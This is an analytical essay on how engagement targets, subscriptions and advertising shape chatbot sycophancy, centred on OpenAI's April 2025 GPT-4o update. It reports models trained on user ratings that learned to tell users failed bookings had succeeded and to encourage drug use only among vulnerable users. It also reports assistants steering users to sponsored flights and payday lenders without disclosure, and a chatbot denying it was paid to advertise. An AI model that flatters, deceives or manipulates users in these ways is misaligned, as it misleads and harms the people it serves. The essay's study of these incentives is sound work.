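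OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research than about usage. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokesperson said that returning users show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a reasonable inference for a coding assistant, but people may also come back for praise, which would raise the return rate just as usefulness does.

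OpenAI had already trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. People involved in the training said the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, another Journal report, quoted by the blogger ziyunli, adds that early versions trained heavily on such user signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users seem to have liked GPT-4o for something other than better answers to hard questions.

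For the April update, OpenAI changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One addition was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

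Engineers built many versions of the update, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that did best on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, staff raised concerns before the release and the company went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it.

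OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks didn't measure it, even though Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained that it praised everything. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

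That version, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an earlier version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, and let some users try new models earlier. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. In August 2025, its default model became GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some people found the new model cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

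OpenAI had changed its tests but kept the kind of growth target that had favoured HH. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and warned staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time of the April update. As late as December 2025, Altman told employees that OpenAI would delay its advertising plans to focus on the core product, according to Fortune (2025). The episode therefore shows the effect of pressure for growth, not of advertising. More daily users gave OpenAI more potential subscribers and helped it justify its valuation to investors, whose billions it needed for chips and data centres.

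### Training on simulated users

OpenAI combined users' ratings with other reward signals. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when it is trained mainly on users' approval. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, with other language models playing the users.

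The experiment covered 28 scenarios in four settings. Simulated users discussed harmful temptations such as drug use with a therapy chatbot, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the users' positive and negative ratings, then repeated the process.

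Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement. The booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated bad news poorly.

Real users wouldn't all reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. Most rated sound advice highly, while a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members from their background information, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

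An A/B test could easily miss this, because average ratings would go up and 98% of the people in the test would see nothing wrong. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed it too. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as the original model.

Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, although it did improve the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of making a booking.

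These results show that training on approval can produce targeting, but not that any commercial chatbot targets users this way. The researchers used simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble, although they found similar harmful behaviour in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Meta's Love experiment, the nearest test with real people, also found the strongest response in emotional conversations. However, Han and colleagues reported results by type of use, so their results don't show whether the model treated a small group of vulnerable people differently.

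### Deliberate choice or by-product?

Critics who see flattery as a business decision can cite the user return rate OpenAI tracked and the warning it overrode. The Decoder, for example, interprets the Times investigation as evidence that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT specifically to increase interaction.

There is also good evidence that flattery is a by-product of training. Chandra and colleagues attribute it to RLHF, because users often reward replies they find agreeable. Days after the GPT-4o rollback, Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem that would take substantial changes in training to fix. The 54-model comparison supports the view that the problem is industry-wide, since it found sycophancy at companies with very different sources of income. OpenAI also wrote rules against sycophancy and quickly withdrew a model that had made people more likely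 to return, which is hard to explain if it had set out to flatter its users.

The GPT-4o evidence fits a combination of the two. Neither OpenAI nor the employees quoted in the Times describe an instruction to make the chatbot flattering, so the flattery was probably accidental. But managers decided to release the model on the strength of favourable figures from users, despite a warning from their own specialists. OpenAI had also chosen what to measure, tracking daily use for two years without adding a sycophancy test to its release process.

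Flattery is harder to call accidental once a company knows about it. After April 2025, OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic and continued to offer it. But it reportedly did so because of GG's technical abilities, so the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted the flattery.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also combine the two explanations in *Position*. They argue that training rewards whatever pleases a user in the next reply, and that retention goals and usage-based pricing reinforce this, because the benefits of honest advice may take months to appear and companies rarely measure them. They argue from incentives and don't test whether companies with different pricing train their models differently.

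Internal records could show how much of a chatbot's flattery its company intended. Georgetown Law suggests asking whether the executives responsible for sycophancy are paid according to user growth, average revenue per user or daily messages per active user. Such a bonus wouldn't prove that anyone wanted flattery, but it would show how a financial target reaches the person who approves a release. The choice of measure would also be informative, because rewarding executives for more messages makes much more sense if messages bring in money than if customers pay a flat fee.

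Georgetown Law also asks who approves updates, whether sycophancy counts in staff performance measures, and whether financial pressure contributed to releasing models with known risks. The answers would be most useful alongside the test results that managers saw. HH differed from other candidates in many ways, so its success doesn't show that OpenAI selected it for flattery. The choice would clearly be deliberate if a company had compared two versions that differed only in flattery, found that the more flattering one kept more subscribers, and released it for that reason.

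An abandoned fix for sycophancy would be equally strong evidence. Engineers might have added a penalty on agreement, like the one Shapira and colleagues derive, and found that the chatbot became more honest but fewer people came back. If managers then removed the penalty, they would have chosen flattery knowing that it brought more users back.

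## What does a flat subscription reward?

Under a flat fee, each extra message adds to a company's costs but not its revenue. Defenders of subscriptions conclude that the company has no reason to prolong a conversation, and that it does best when it solves the subscriber's problem quickly and leaves them satisfied enough to renew.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made this argument in two interviews in August 2025. In Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, an episode of The Verge's Decoder podcast, he said OpenAI had no "particular incentive" to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, because the product is free and people who like it subscribe. He contrasted this with social media, where he felt that business incentives conflict with doing the right thing. In Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*, an interview held the day before GPT-5 launched, he said that people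 should judge the flattering GPT-4o update of that April partly by OpenAI's business model, and that the company regarded such behaviour as a bug.

The columnist Parmy Olson made a similar case in The Japan Times the same month. She said subscriptions were good for users' wellbeing because they lead companies to make chatbots as useful as possible. But she didn't expect the model to last, since subscription revenue has a limit and advertising was the obvious next source of income. OpenAI began testing ads six months later, so Turley's description no longer applies to people on the free and Go plans.

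OpenAI introduced subscriptions to turn away less serious users, because demand kept taking the site down in ChatGPT's early months. Turley settled on $20 after posting a four-question pricing survey on the chat service Discord. The company didn't choose subscriptions for their effect on its incentives, and Turley came to see them as well aligned with users only later.

### What a flattered subscriber is worth

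On a $20 plan, the notional user from the first section, who sends 600 messages a month at a cent each and stays for 10 months, brings in a profit of $14 a month, or $140 in total. The general formula is:

profit per subscriber = (monthly fee − monthly cost of messages) ÷ monthly churn

Suppose flattery makes this user send 100 more messages a month, lowers churn from 10% to 8%, or does both.

| Effect of flattery | Messages per month | Monthly margin | Expected stay | Total profit |
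|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | $14.00 | 10 months | $140.00 |
| More chatting only | 700 | $13.00 | 10 months | $130.00 |
| More chatting and lower churn | 700 | $13.00 | 12.5 months | $162.50 |
| Much more chatting and lower churn | 880 | $11.20 | 12.5 months | $140.00 |
| Lower churn only | 600 | $14.00 | 12.5 months | $175.00 |

Turley and Olson are right about long chats, because flattery that only makes a subscriber send more messages costs the company $10. But if the flattery also lowers churn to 8%, the company gains $22.50 despite the extra messages. That gain disappears only when the user sends about 280 extra messages a month, nearly 50% more than before.

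Flattery is profitable whenever it reduces churn by a larger proportion than it reduces the monthly margin. A hundred extra messages cost $1, or about 7% of the $14 margin, so churn would only need to fall from 10% to just under 9.3%. That means about seven more subscribers in every thousand would have to stay each month.

The cost of long chats matters less with cheaper models. If each message cost a twentieth of a cent, roughly the list price of OpenAI's smallest GPT-6 model, a fall in churn from 10% to 8% would cover the cost of almost 7,900 extra messages a month. Most people would reach their plan's usage limit or run out of time long before sending that many.

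The most profitable case is the last row of the table, where the user stays subscribed longer without chatting more. A flat fee discourages long conversations, but people can become dependent on a chatbot through short ones. Someone might ask it to approve every purchase and every text to their partner, but send only five short messages a day. Those messages would cost the company $1.50 a month, and the person might find it very hard to cancel.

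The fall in churn to 8% is an assumption, and under the same formula a company would also gain by keeping subscribers through accurate answers or better features. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a newer model made people more willing to return, but extra flattery did not. To measure how flattery affects churn, a company would have to run an A/B test long enough to observe several renewals.

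### Why OpenAI counts return visits

Although each visit costs OpenAI money under a flat fee, the company tracks how often people come back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. OpenAI also expects people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps to "subscribe for the long haul". Turley similarly told Rachitsky that OpenAI doesn't care about time spent and looks at retention instead.

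Return visits help a subscription business predict renewals. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on customer behaviour that links short-term engagement to later retention. Newspapers similarly use reading data to predict renewals.

But a team that has to increase daily visits may do so even when the extra visits don't affect renewals. It might make the chatbot more inviting to people who would have renewed anyway, at a small loss to the company. The sycophantic update of April 2025 did well on daily visits.

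Turley estimated that about a third of ChatGPT's improvements in retention came from work on the model itself, including making it better at popular tasks and adjusting its personality. He credited another third to features such as search and memory, and the rest to ordinary product changes, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. His estimate means that OpenAI thinks a model's personality can help bring people back, though it doesn't separate the effect of personality from that of ability.

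Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that online platforms infer what people want from what they do, yet people often make choices in the moment that conflict with what they actually want. So a return visit doesn't prove that a product was useful. The researchers think this problem is more fundamental than any platform's incentives. A subscription company could therefore sincerely try to satisfy its users and still mistake a habit they regret for satisfaction.

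### Turning free users into subscribers

In August 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and the last figure Turley remembered for subscribers was 20 million, so fewer than 3% of users were paying. Turley told Heath that he saw the large free audience as a funnel for finding people willing to pay, not as a liability.

A few new subscribers can pay for a lot of free chatting. Suppose 1,000 free users each send 100 messages a month, which costs the company $1,000. If flattery makes each of them send another 20, the company spends an extra $200. It recovers that money if two more users subscribe, since each new subscriber is worth $140.

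Free plans also limit the number of messages, so a person who reaches the limit during an absorbing conversation can pay to continue. The company may therefore profit from holding a free user's attention, even though the same conversation would only add to its costs once the person had subscribed. No one outside the companies knows how often people subscribe for this reason.

In a theoretical model by Zhang and colleagues, a free user gains experience from ad-free answers, which cost the company money and bring in no immediate income. The user subscribes once that experience passes a threshold. The company should therefore give an ad-free answer unless the immediate income from an ad is worth more than the user's future loyalty and likely subscription.

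This result supports the idea that subscriptions reward good service, but in the model, an answer that only pleases a user counts the same as one that helps them. Any ad-free answer that the user engages with adds to their experience and brings them closer to subscribing. If people engage more with flattering answers, then by the same reasoning the company has a motive to flatter them.

### Subscribers who forget to cancel

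Some people keep paying for a product they no longer use. By the formula above, they are the most profitable subscribers until they cancel, because the company keeps the full $20.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the attendance and payments of 7,752 members at three New England health clubs. Members who paid a monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. Each visit cost them more than $17, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Eighty per cent would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average member missed out on about $600 in savings.

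Members expected to go to the gym 9.5 times a month, more than twice as often as they actually went. Those who quit cancelled an average of 2.3 months after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people are overconfident about how often they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel if they stop.

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) measured inertia at ten large US subscription services, including entertainment services and newspapers, by studying what happened when banks replaced subscribers' payment cards. A subscriber with a new card typically has to update their payment details, so they must actively decide whether to continue. The share of initial subscribers who remained fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and by about 8 points a month around a card replacement.

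The researchers then estimated how much revenue the services gained from inertia. If inertia comes from inattention, on average only 18% of subscribers actively decide whether to stay in a typical month, and inertia raises revenue by 87%. The increase ranges from 14% at one service to 230% at another, where the average subscription would last 3.9 months instead of 14.2 if every subscriber actively decided every month. If inertia comes from the trouble of cancelling, the average increase is 120%. Under the inattention model, requiring subscribers to choose every six months whether to stay would remove 45% of the extra revenue.

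Einav and colleagues couldn't determine how much each cause contributed. They also assumed the same people would sign up at the same prices, though some might not subscribe if they foresaw their own inertia. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

A company that earns money from forgotten subscriptions has a reason to leave those subscribers alone. Its chatbot can't flatter someone who never opens it, and an email inviting them back might remind them to cancel. Renewals are also a poor measure of satisfaction, since some long-term subscribers may have stopped using the product. OpenAI can avoid mistaking renewals for satisfaction by counting active users, but it then has a reason to encourage frequent visits.

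### GPT-4o and the price of warmth

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan kept the older models. On Reddit, one person wrote that they had lost their only friend overnight, and another that they were scared to talk to GPT-5 because it felt like cheating.

Users also filled Sam Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit with requests to restore GPT-4o. Altman soon agreed to let Plus subscribers choose it again, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). He said OpenAI would watch how much people used the model before deciding how long to keep it.

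OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, so free users who missed it had to subscribe. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, a model known for pleasing people was now a benefit of a subscription. This fits the calculation above, in which a company gains from anything that makes subscribers reluctant to leave.

However, Turley didn't describe the decision as a response to lost revenue. Four days after the launch, he told Heath that usage and growth looked good and acknowledged that running an old model costs money. He said OpenAI had underestimated how many committed users it had on plans below Pro, and that making decisions from short-term metrics can ruin a product. The company may still have feared cancellations, which could take weeks to appear in its figures, but the interview contains no evidence that they had begun.

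Turley also said that he hadn't wanted to build a product that people would call their only and best friend, and that OpenAI should take this side effect seriously. In the same interview, he said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5. OpenAI later said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. According to Techzine, the company said their feedback directly shaped its newer models. The preferences of some paying customers can therefore affect the chatbot that everyone else uses.

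We can't tell from the protest how much subscribers would pay for flattery, because GPT-4o offered other things. 量子位 describes an analysis of nearly 1,500 posts in which some people relied on the model for work and others valued it as a companion. A companion can be warm without being sycophantic. The protesters also chose to speak up, so they may not resemble other subscribers. Only OpenAI could know how many people subscribed to get GPT-4o back, or would have cancelled without it.

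OpenAI's support for GPT-4o didn't last. In September 2025, users who had selected it noticed that a different model was answering their emotional or sensitive messages, which Turley explained as a safety measure. Families had begun suing OpenAI in August, and plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users in long conversations. Users' attachment to a model may lead to legal costs that the $14 monthly margin doesn't include.

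In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But only paying subscribers had access to the model selector, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so that figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among them. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is about 2% of subscribers, or somewhat less if subscribers use ChatGPT more often than others. Supporters of GPT-4o also objected that ChatGPT kept switching them to GPT-5, so they had to reselect GPT-4o by hand.

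Some users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, and about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters two weeks after the retirement. By October 2026, a petition to keep the model had almost 24,000 signatures. OpenAI retired the model despite the remaining demand, which suggests that it didn't think meeting that demand was worth the cost and risk. It may also have expected its newer, warmer models to keep most of these subscribers.

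Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI scheduled the earliest version for removal on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date the model leaves the API.

Users protested again in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. They complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Some of the anger over GPT-4o may likewise have come from losing a familiar product, and people could be angry about losing a chatbot that never flattered them.

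## What does advertising reward?

Advertising rewards different things depending on what advertisers pay for. On social media, they often pay each time someone sees an ad. Ads appear between posts, so the company earns more the longer people keep scrolling. Search advertisers usually pay only when someone clicks, and some pay only for a sale. A shoe shop will pay well for a click from someone who has just typed "running shoes size 9", but has no use for one from someone checking the date of a battle. A search company therefore earns more when people ask questions that lead to a purchase, even if they leave within seconds.

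Chatbots have features of both. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) explains that search advertisers can bid on a keyword because it reveals what a person is looking for, but a chatbot user's intent changes during a conversation. Someone may complain about back pain for ten messages, which few advertisers would pay to appear alongside, and then ask which mattress to buy. Most ChatGPT ad campaigns resemble search ads in that advertisers pay for clicks or purchases.

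### Long chats and shopping questions

Suppose the example user from earlier sections has no subscription, and ads bring in 2 cents per message. Each message still costs 1 cent to answer, so the company makes a profit of $6 a month on 600 messages, or $60 over the 10 months the user stays.

Suppose advertisers pay by the click instead. The user brings in the same $12 of revenue a month, but all of it comes from 30 shopping questions that earn an average of 40 cents each. The other 570 messages earn nothing. The table shows the total profit from this user under each kind of advertising.

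| Change in the user's behaviour | Paid per view | Paid per click |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 100 more messages a month, none about shopping | $70.00 | $50.00 |
| Churn falls from 10% to 8% | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| 100 more messages and 8% churn | $87.50 | $62.50 |
| 10 more shopping questions a month | $61.00 | $99.00 |

Under view-based advertising, if flattery makes a user send 100 more messages and lowers churn to 8%, the user's value to the company rises from $60 to $87.50. The extra messages and the lower churn both help the company, but on a $20 subscription the same extra messages cost it $10.

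When advertisers pay by the click, the chatbot company loses money on the extra messages that flattery prompts, as it does with a subscription. Flattery is then profitable only if it also makes users stay with the service for longer. Ten more shopping questions are worth much more to the company than a hundred more messages about anything else.

With these numbers, keeping a user for longer is worth less under advertising than under a subscription. Lower churn alone adds $15 to the value of the ad-supported user, who brings in $6 for each extra month, and $35 to the value of the subscriber, who brings in $14. So a subscription may reward flattery more if flattery mainly stops people from leaving, while view-based advertising rewards it more if it mainly makes them talk more.

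Two cents per message is also far more than ChatGPT earns from ads today. Its ads reached an annual rate of $3 billion around Cyber Monday in 2026, or about 25 cents a month for each of its billion weekly users. Some of those users pay for ad-free plans, so the average for people who see ads is higher, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near $12. For now, an extra message probably makes money only if it is very cheap to answer or leads to a purchase. The $100 billion that OpenAI has projected for 2030 would come to about $8 a month for each of today's users, which could make longer chats quite profitable.

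### Pleasing the user and pleasing the sponsor

Sycophancy is often unrelated to steering users toward sponsors. If a chatbot tells someone their plan to leave a steady job and write a novel is inspired, no advertiser gains or loses. The company may profit because the user enjoys the conversation and comes back, but it would profit in the same way without sponsors.

They conflict when the user already prefers a rival's product, which a sycophantic chatbot would praise and a sponsor would want it to disparage.

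The user's wishes and the advertiser's interests coincide when the user wants to buy what the advertiser sells. Someone who can't afford a $3,000 camera may ask a chatbot whether it would be a sensible investment in their hobby. Saying yes pleases both the user and the camera maker, and the user is unlikely to suspect that the advertiser influenced the answer.

Click-based advertising could reward this kind of flattery even if no sponsor influenced an answer and no one instructed the model to flatter. For example, a user might ask whether to buy a small boat. If the chatbot points out that the mooring fees alone exceed the user's holiday budget, the conversation may end there. If it calls the boat a wonderful idea, the user may go on to ask about engines, insurance and life jackets, and each question is a chance to show an ad. A company that compared models by their ad income could therefore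 end up choosing one that gives users more encouragement to spend. There is no evidence that any chatbot company has done this.

### Two theories of ad-funded platforms

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) compares advertising with subscriptions in a theoretical model of an online platform. The platform offers entertainment, and a single firm uses it to advertise a product that suits some users and not others. The ads give users real information about whether the product suits them, but sometimes make it look good to users it doesn't suit.

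Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes a product look good to people it doesn't suit, and naive users underestimate it. Suppose the product suits half of all users, and an ad makes it look good to everyone it suits and to 40% of the rest. Out of 100 people, 70 will like what they see, and the product will suit 50 of them. A sophisticated user who likes what they see concludes there is a 71% chance the product suits them, while a completely naive user is certain it does.

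Naive users therefore buy too much, and the firm and the platform profit from showing them more ads. If the platform has to choose between a free plan with ads and a paid plan without them, it chooses the free plan if naive users are naive enough. It then shows so many ads that sophisticated users stay away. Naive users end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Sophisticated users lose too, because the extra demand leads the firm to raise its price for everyone.

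If the platform can offer several plans, it typically puts naive users on an ad-heavy plan and charges sophisticated users a subscription. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this increases the welfare loss. Competition between sellers doesn't eliminate the loss. Two firms selling identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit, but ads persuade different people that different products suit them, so both firms can charge more. Competition between platforms only partly reduces the loss, because naive users overvalue the ads and don't avoid the platforms that show the most.

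In the model by Zhang and colleagues from the previous section, a chatbot company should show an ad only if the ad would earn more now than an ad-free answer is worth in the long run. Suppose an ad-free answer raises the chance that a user will subscribe by 0.05 percentage points, and a subscriber is worth $140, as before. The answer is then worth 0.0005 × $140 = 7 cents in future income, so the company should show an ad that would earn 20 cents but not one that would earn 4. Under this rule, a question about mattresses is likely to get an ad and a question about a battle isn't.

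In this model, seeing more ads makes users more likely to leave for good, but it also makes those who stay more willing to pay for an ad-free plan. In simulations, heavy advertising brought in more money at first, then shrank the audience and slowed subscription growth. A company that later removed the ads couldn't recover what it would have gained by starting without them. Competition strengthens the case for ad-free answers because annoyed users can switch to a competitor.

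Neither model includes flattery. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the time people spend on the platform as fixed, so their result can't show whether advertising leads a company to prolong use. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the company decides whether to attach an ad but never changes the answer. The two papers can therefore explain how advertising might harm users or be self-limiting, but any conclusion about sycophancy needs a further assumption.

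One such assumption is that flattery makes people trust ads more. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a chatbot more when it took their side in a quarrel. If that trust extended to the products the chatbot mentioned, flattery would turn some sophisticated users into naive ones. Acemoglu and colleagues find that being able to choose how persuasive its ads are gives a platform more reason to target naive users and leaves people worse off. But nobody in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was shopping, so the link between flattery and trust in ads is still a guess.

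The two models also differ on how users respond to ads. In Zhang and colleagues' model, ads drive users away, which protects them from a greedy company, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, naive users overvalue ads and stay. Which assumption is more accurate for chatbots depends partly on whether people can recognize ads.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

A company could also have its chatbot favour advertisers in the answers themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with 23 language models from seven families, which acted as assistants on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, which contains a business's standing instructions to the model, the researchers suggested prioritising certain airlines that paid the site a commission. Because this was only a suggestion, a model could put the customer first without disobeying.

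In the first experiment, a customer asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, choosing the sponsoring airlines at random each time. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

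In two further tests, the system prompt encouraged the model to promote a sponsor's service when this was necessary for the user's benefit. In one, users wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services. In the other, users were in serious financial trouble, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The table shows the results for four of the models.

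| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Promoted a study service | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 25% | 0 to 1% |

In November 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman repeated an old complaint about search advertising, saying that "ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. If the best result came first anyway, a business would have less reason to pay for a place above it. A chatbot company could similarly profit from answers that left people needing a sponsor's help. In the maths test, however, all the models tried to solve every problem, and some then added a needless recommendation.

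The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose occupation or other details suggested wealth (64% of the time on average) than to customers who seemed poor (49%). Even when the researchers specified that the customer could afford only the cheap ticket, the models recommended the expensive one in 21% of cases.

Wu and colleagues then varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They estimated how much weight each model gave to the customer's interests and to the company's revenue. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. The models seem to have started out inclined to follow the suggestion, rather than calculating how to earn the site more money, and some stopped following it when the customer clearly couldn't afford it.

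In another experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. A purely sycophantic assistant would simply have booked the flight, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative instead. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time, and GPT-5.1 in 94% of conversations with poorer customers when it reasoned before answering. Grok also described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of these replies, although the researchers had assigned the sponsors at random.

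The researchers found no false statements about prices, stopovers or flight times, but omissions were more of a problem. On average, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship, and 21% didn't give the price. Claude 4.5 Opus, which did best on the payday loans, almost never disclosed a sponsorship.

When the system prompt told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, and often did so more than 90% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the study with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tested short prompts that customers could add to their questions. The most effective prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, and to zero in OpenAI's. But customers have to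 suspect a problem before they will think of using such a prompt.

These experiments measure what models do when a business tells them to favour a sponsor, not the effect of the ads in ChatGPT, which OpenAI says it keeps separate from the answers. The results apply more directly to shops and travel sites that build assistants on someone else's model, because they can write whatever system prompt they like. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones.

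### People who don't notice the ads

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; later published as *Ads that Talk Back*) tested how people react to ads inside a chatbot's answers. The researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. It profiled each user from their messages, picked a product related to the topic and worked a mention of it into the reply. For example, a user who asked for a study plan might get a sensible one that included a particular company's online courses.

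The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Each used one of three versions for about half an hour of writing and planning tasks: one without ads, one with unlabelled ads, and one with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an ad. Each version ran on two models, which made six groups of about 30 people.

Among the three GPT-4o groups, people who saw unlabelled ads rated the chatbot highest for helpfulness and credibility, above even those who saw no ads. Some mistook the links to advertised products for references. Better answers don't explain the ratings, since the chatbot with ads did about as well as the ordinary model or slightly worse on standard tests, and another AI model that graded its conversations gave it lower marks in every category.

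The advertising label lowered people's ratings and trust, but about half of the participants shown it didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, and many of them told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise. The chatbot said it wasn't, and the participant later complained that it had lied.

Most participants in the ad groups noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said they had seen the names of two training companies and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. When asked directly about advertising in chatbots, participants found more drawbacks than benefits, and 26 raised manipulation as a concern.

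The groups were small, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. The chatbot also put an ad in every reply where one was even remotely relevant, which a commercial product might not do. But the results suggest a limit to the protection that Zhang and colleagues describe, because people can leave a chatbot over its ads only if they notice them. Hidden ads would let a company earn ad revenue without annoying users, at least until they found out.

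Sponsor steering can feel like good service to users. The GPT-4o participants who saw no label weren't being flattered, yet they rated the chatbot more highly when it made supposedly sponsored recommendations. A company that judges its chatbot's answers by user ratings could miss sponsor steering for the same reason that OpenAI, which partly relied on such ratings, missed sycophancy in April 2025.

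### The ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI chose a more cautious format. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, three weeks before the test began, describes labeled ads that appear below an answer and are visibly separated from it. The company said it wouldn't show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It also ruled out ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Advertisers don't see conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

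If OpenAI enforces these exclusions, it earns no ad revenue during some of the conversations in which flattery could do the most harm. Those conversations may still add to ad revenue later, because OpenAI can use a person's past chats to choose their ads unless they turn personalisation off. Relationship problems aren't among the examples of excluded topics, so it is less clear whether the rule covers a conversation about a divorce.

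OpenAI has said that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". These promises address the dangers of search advertising and social media feeds, but ChatGPT could still flatter users without breaking either one.

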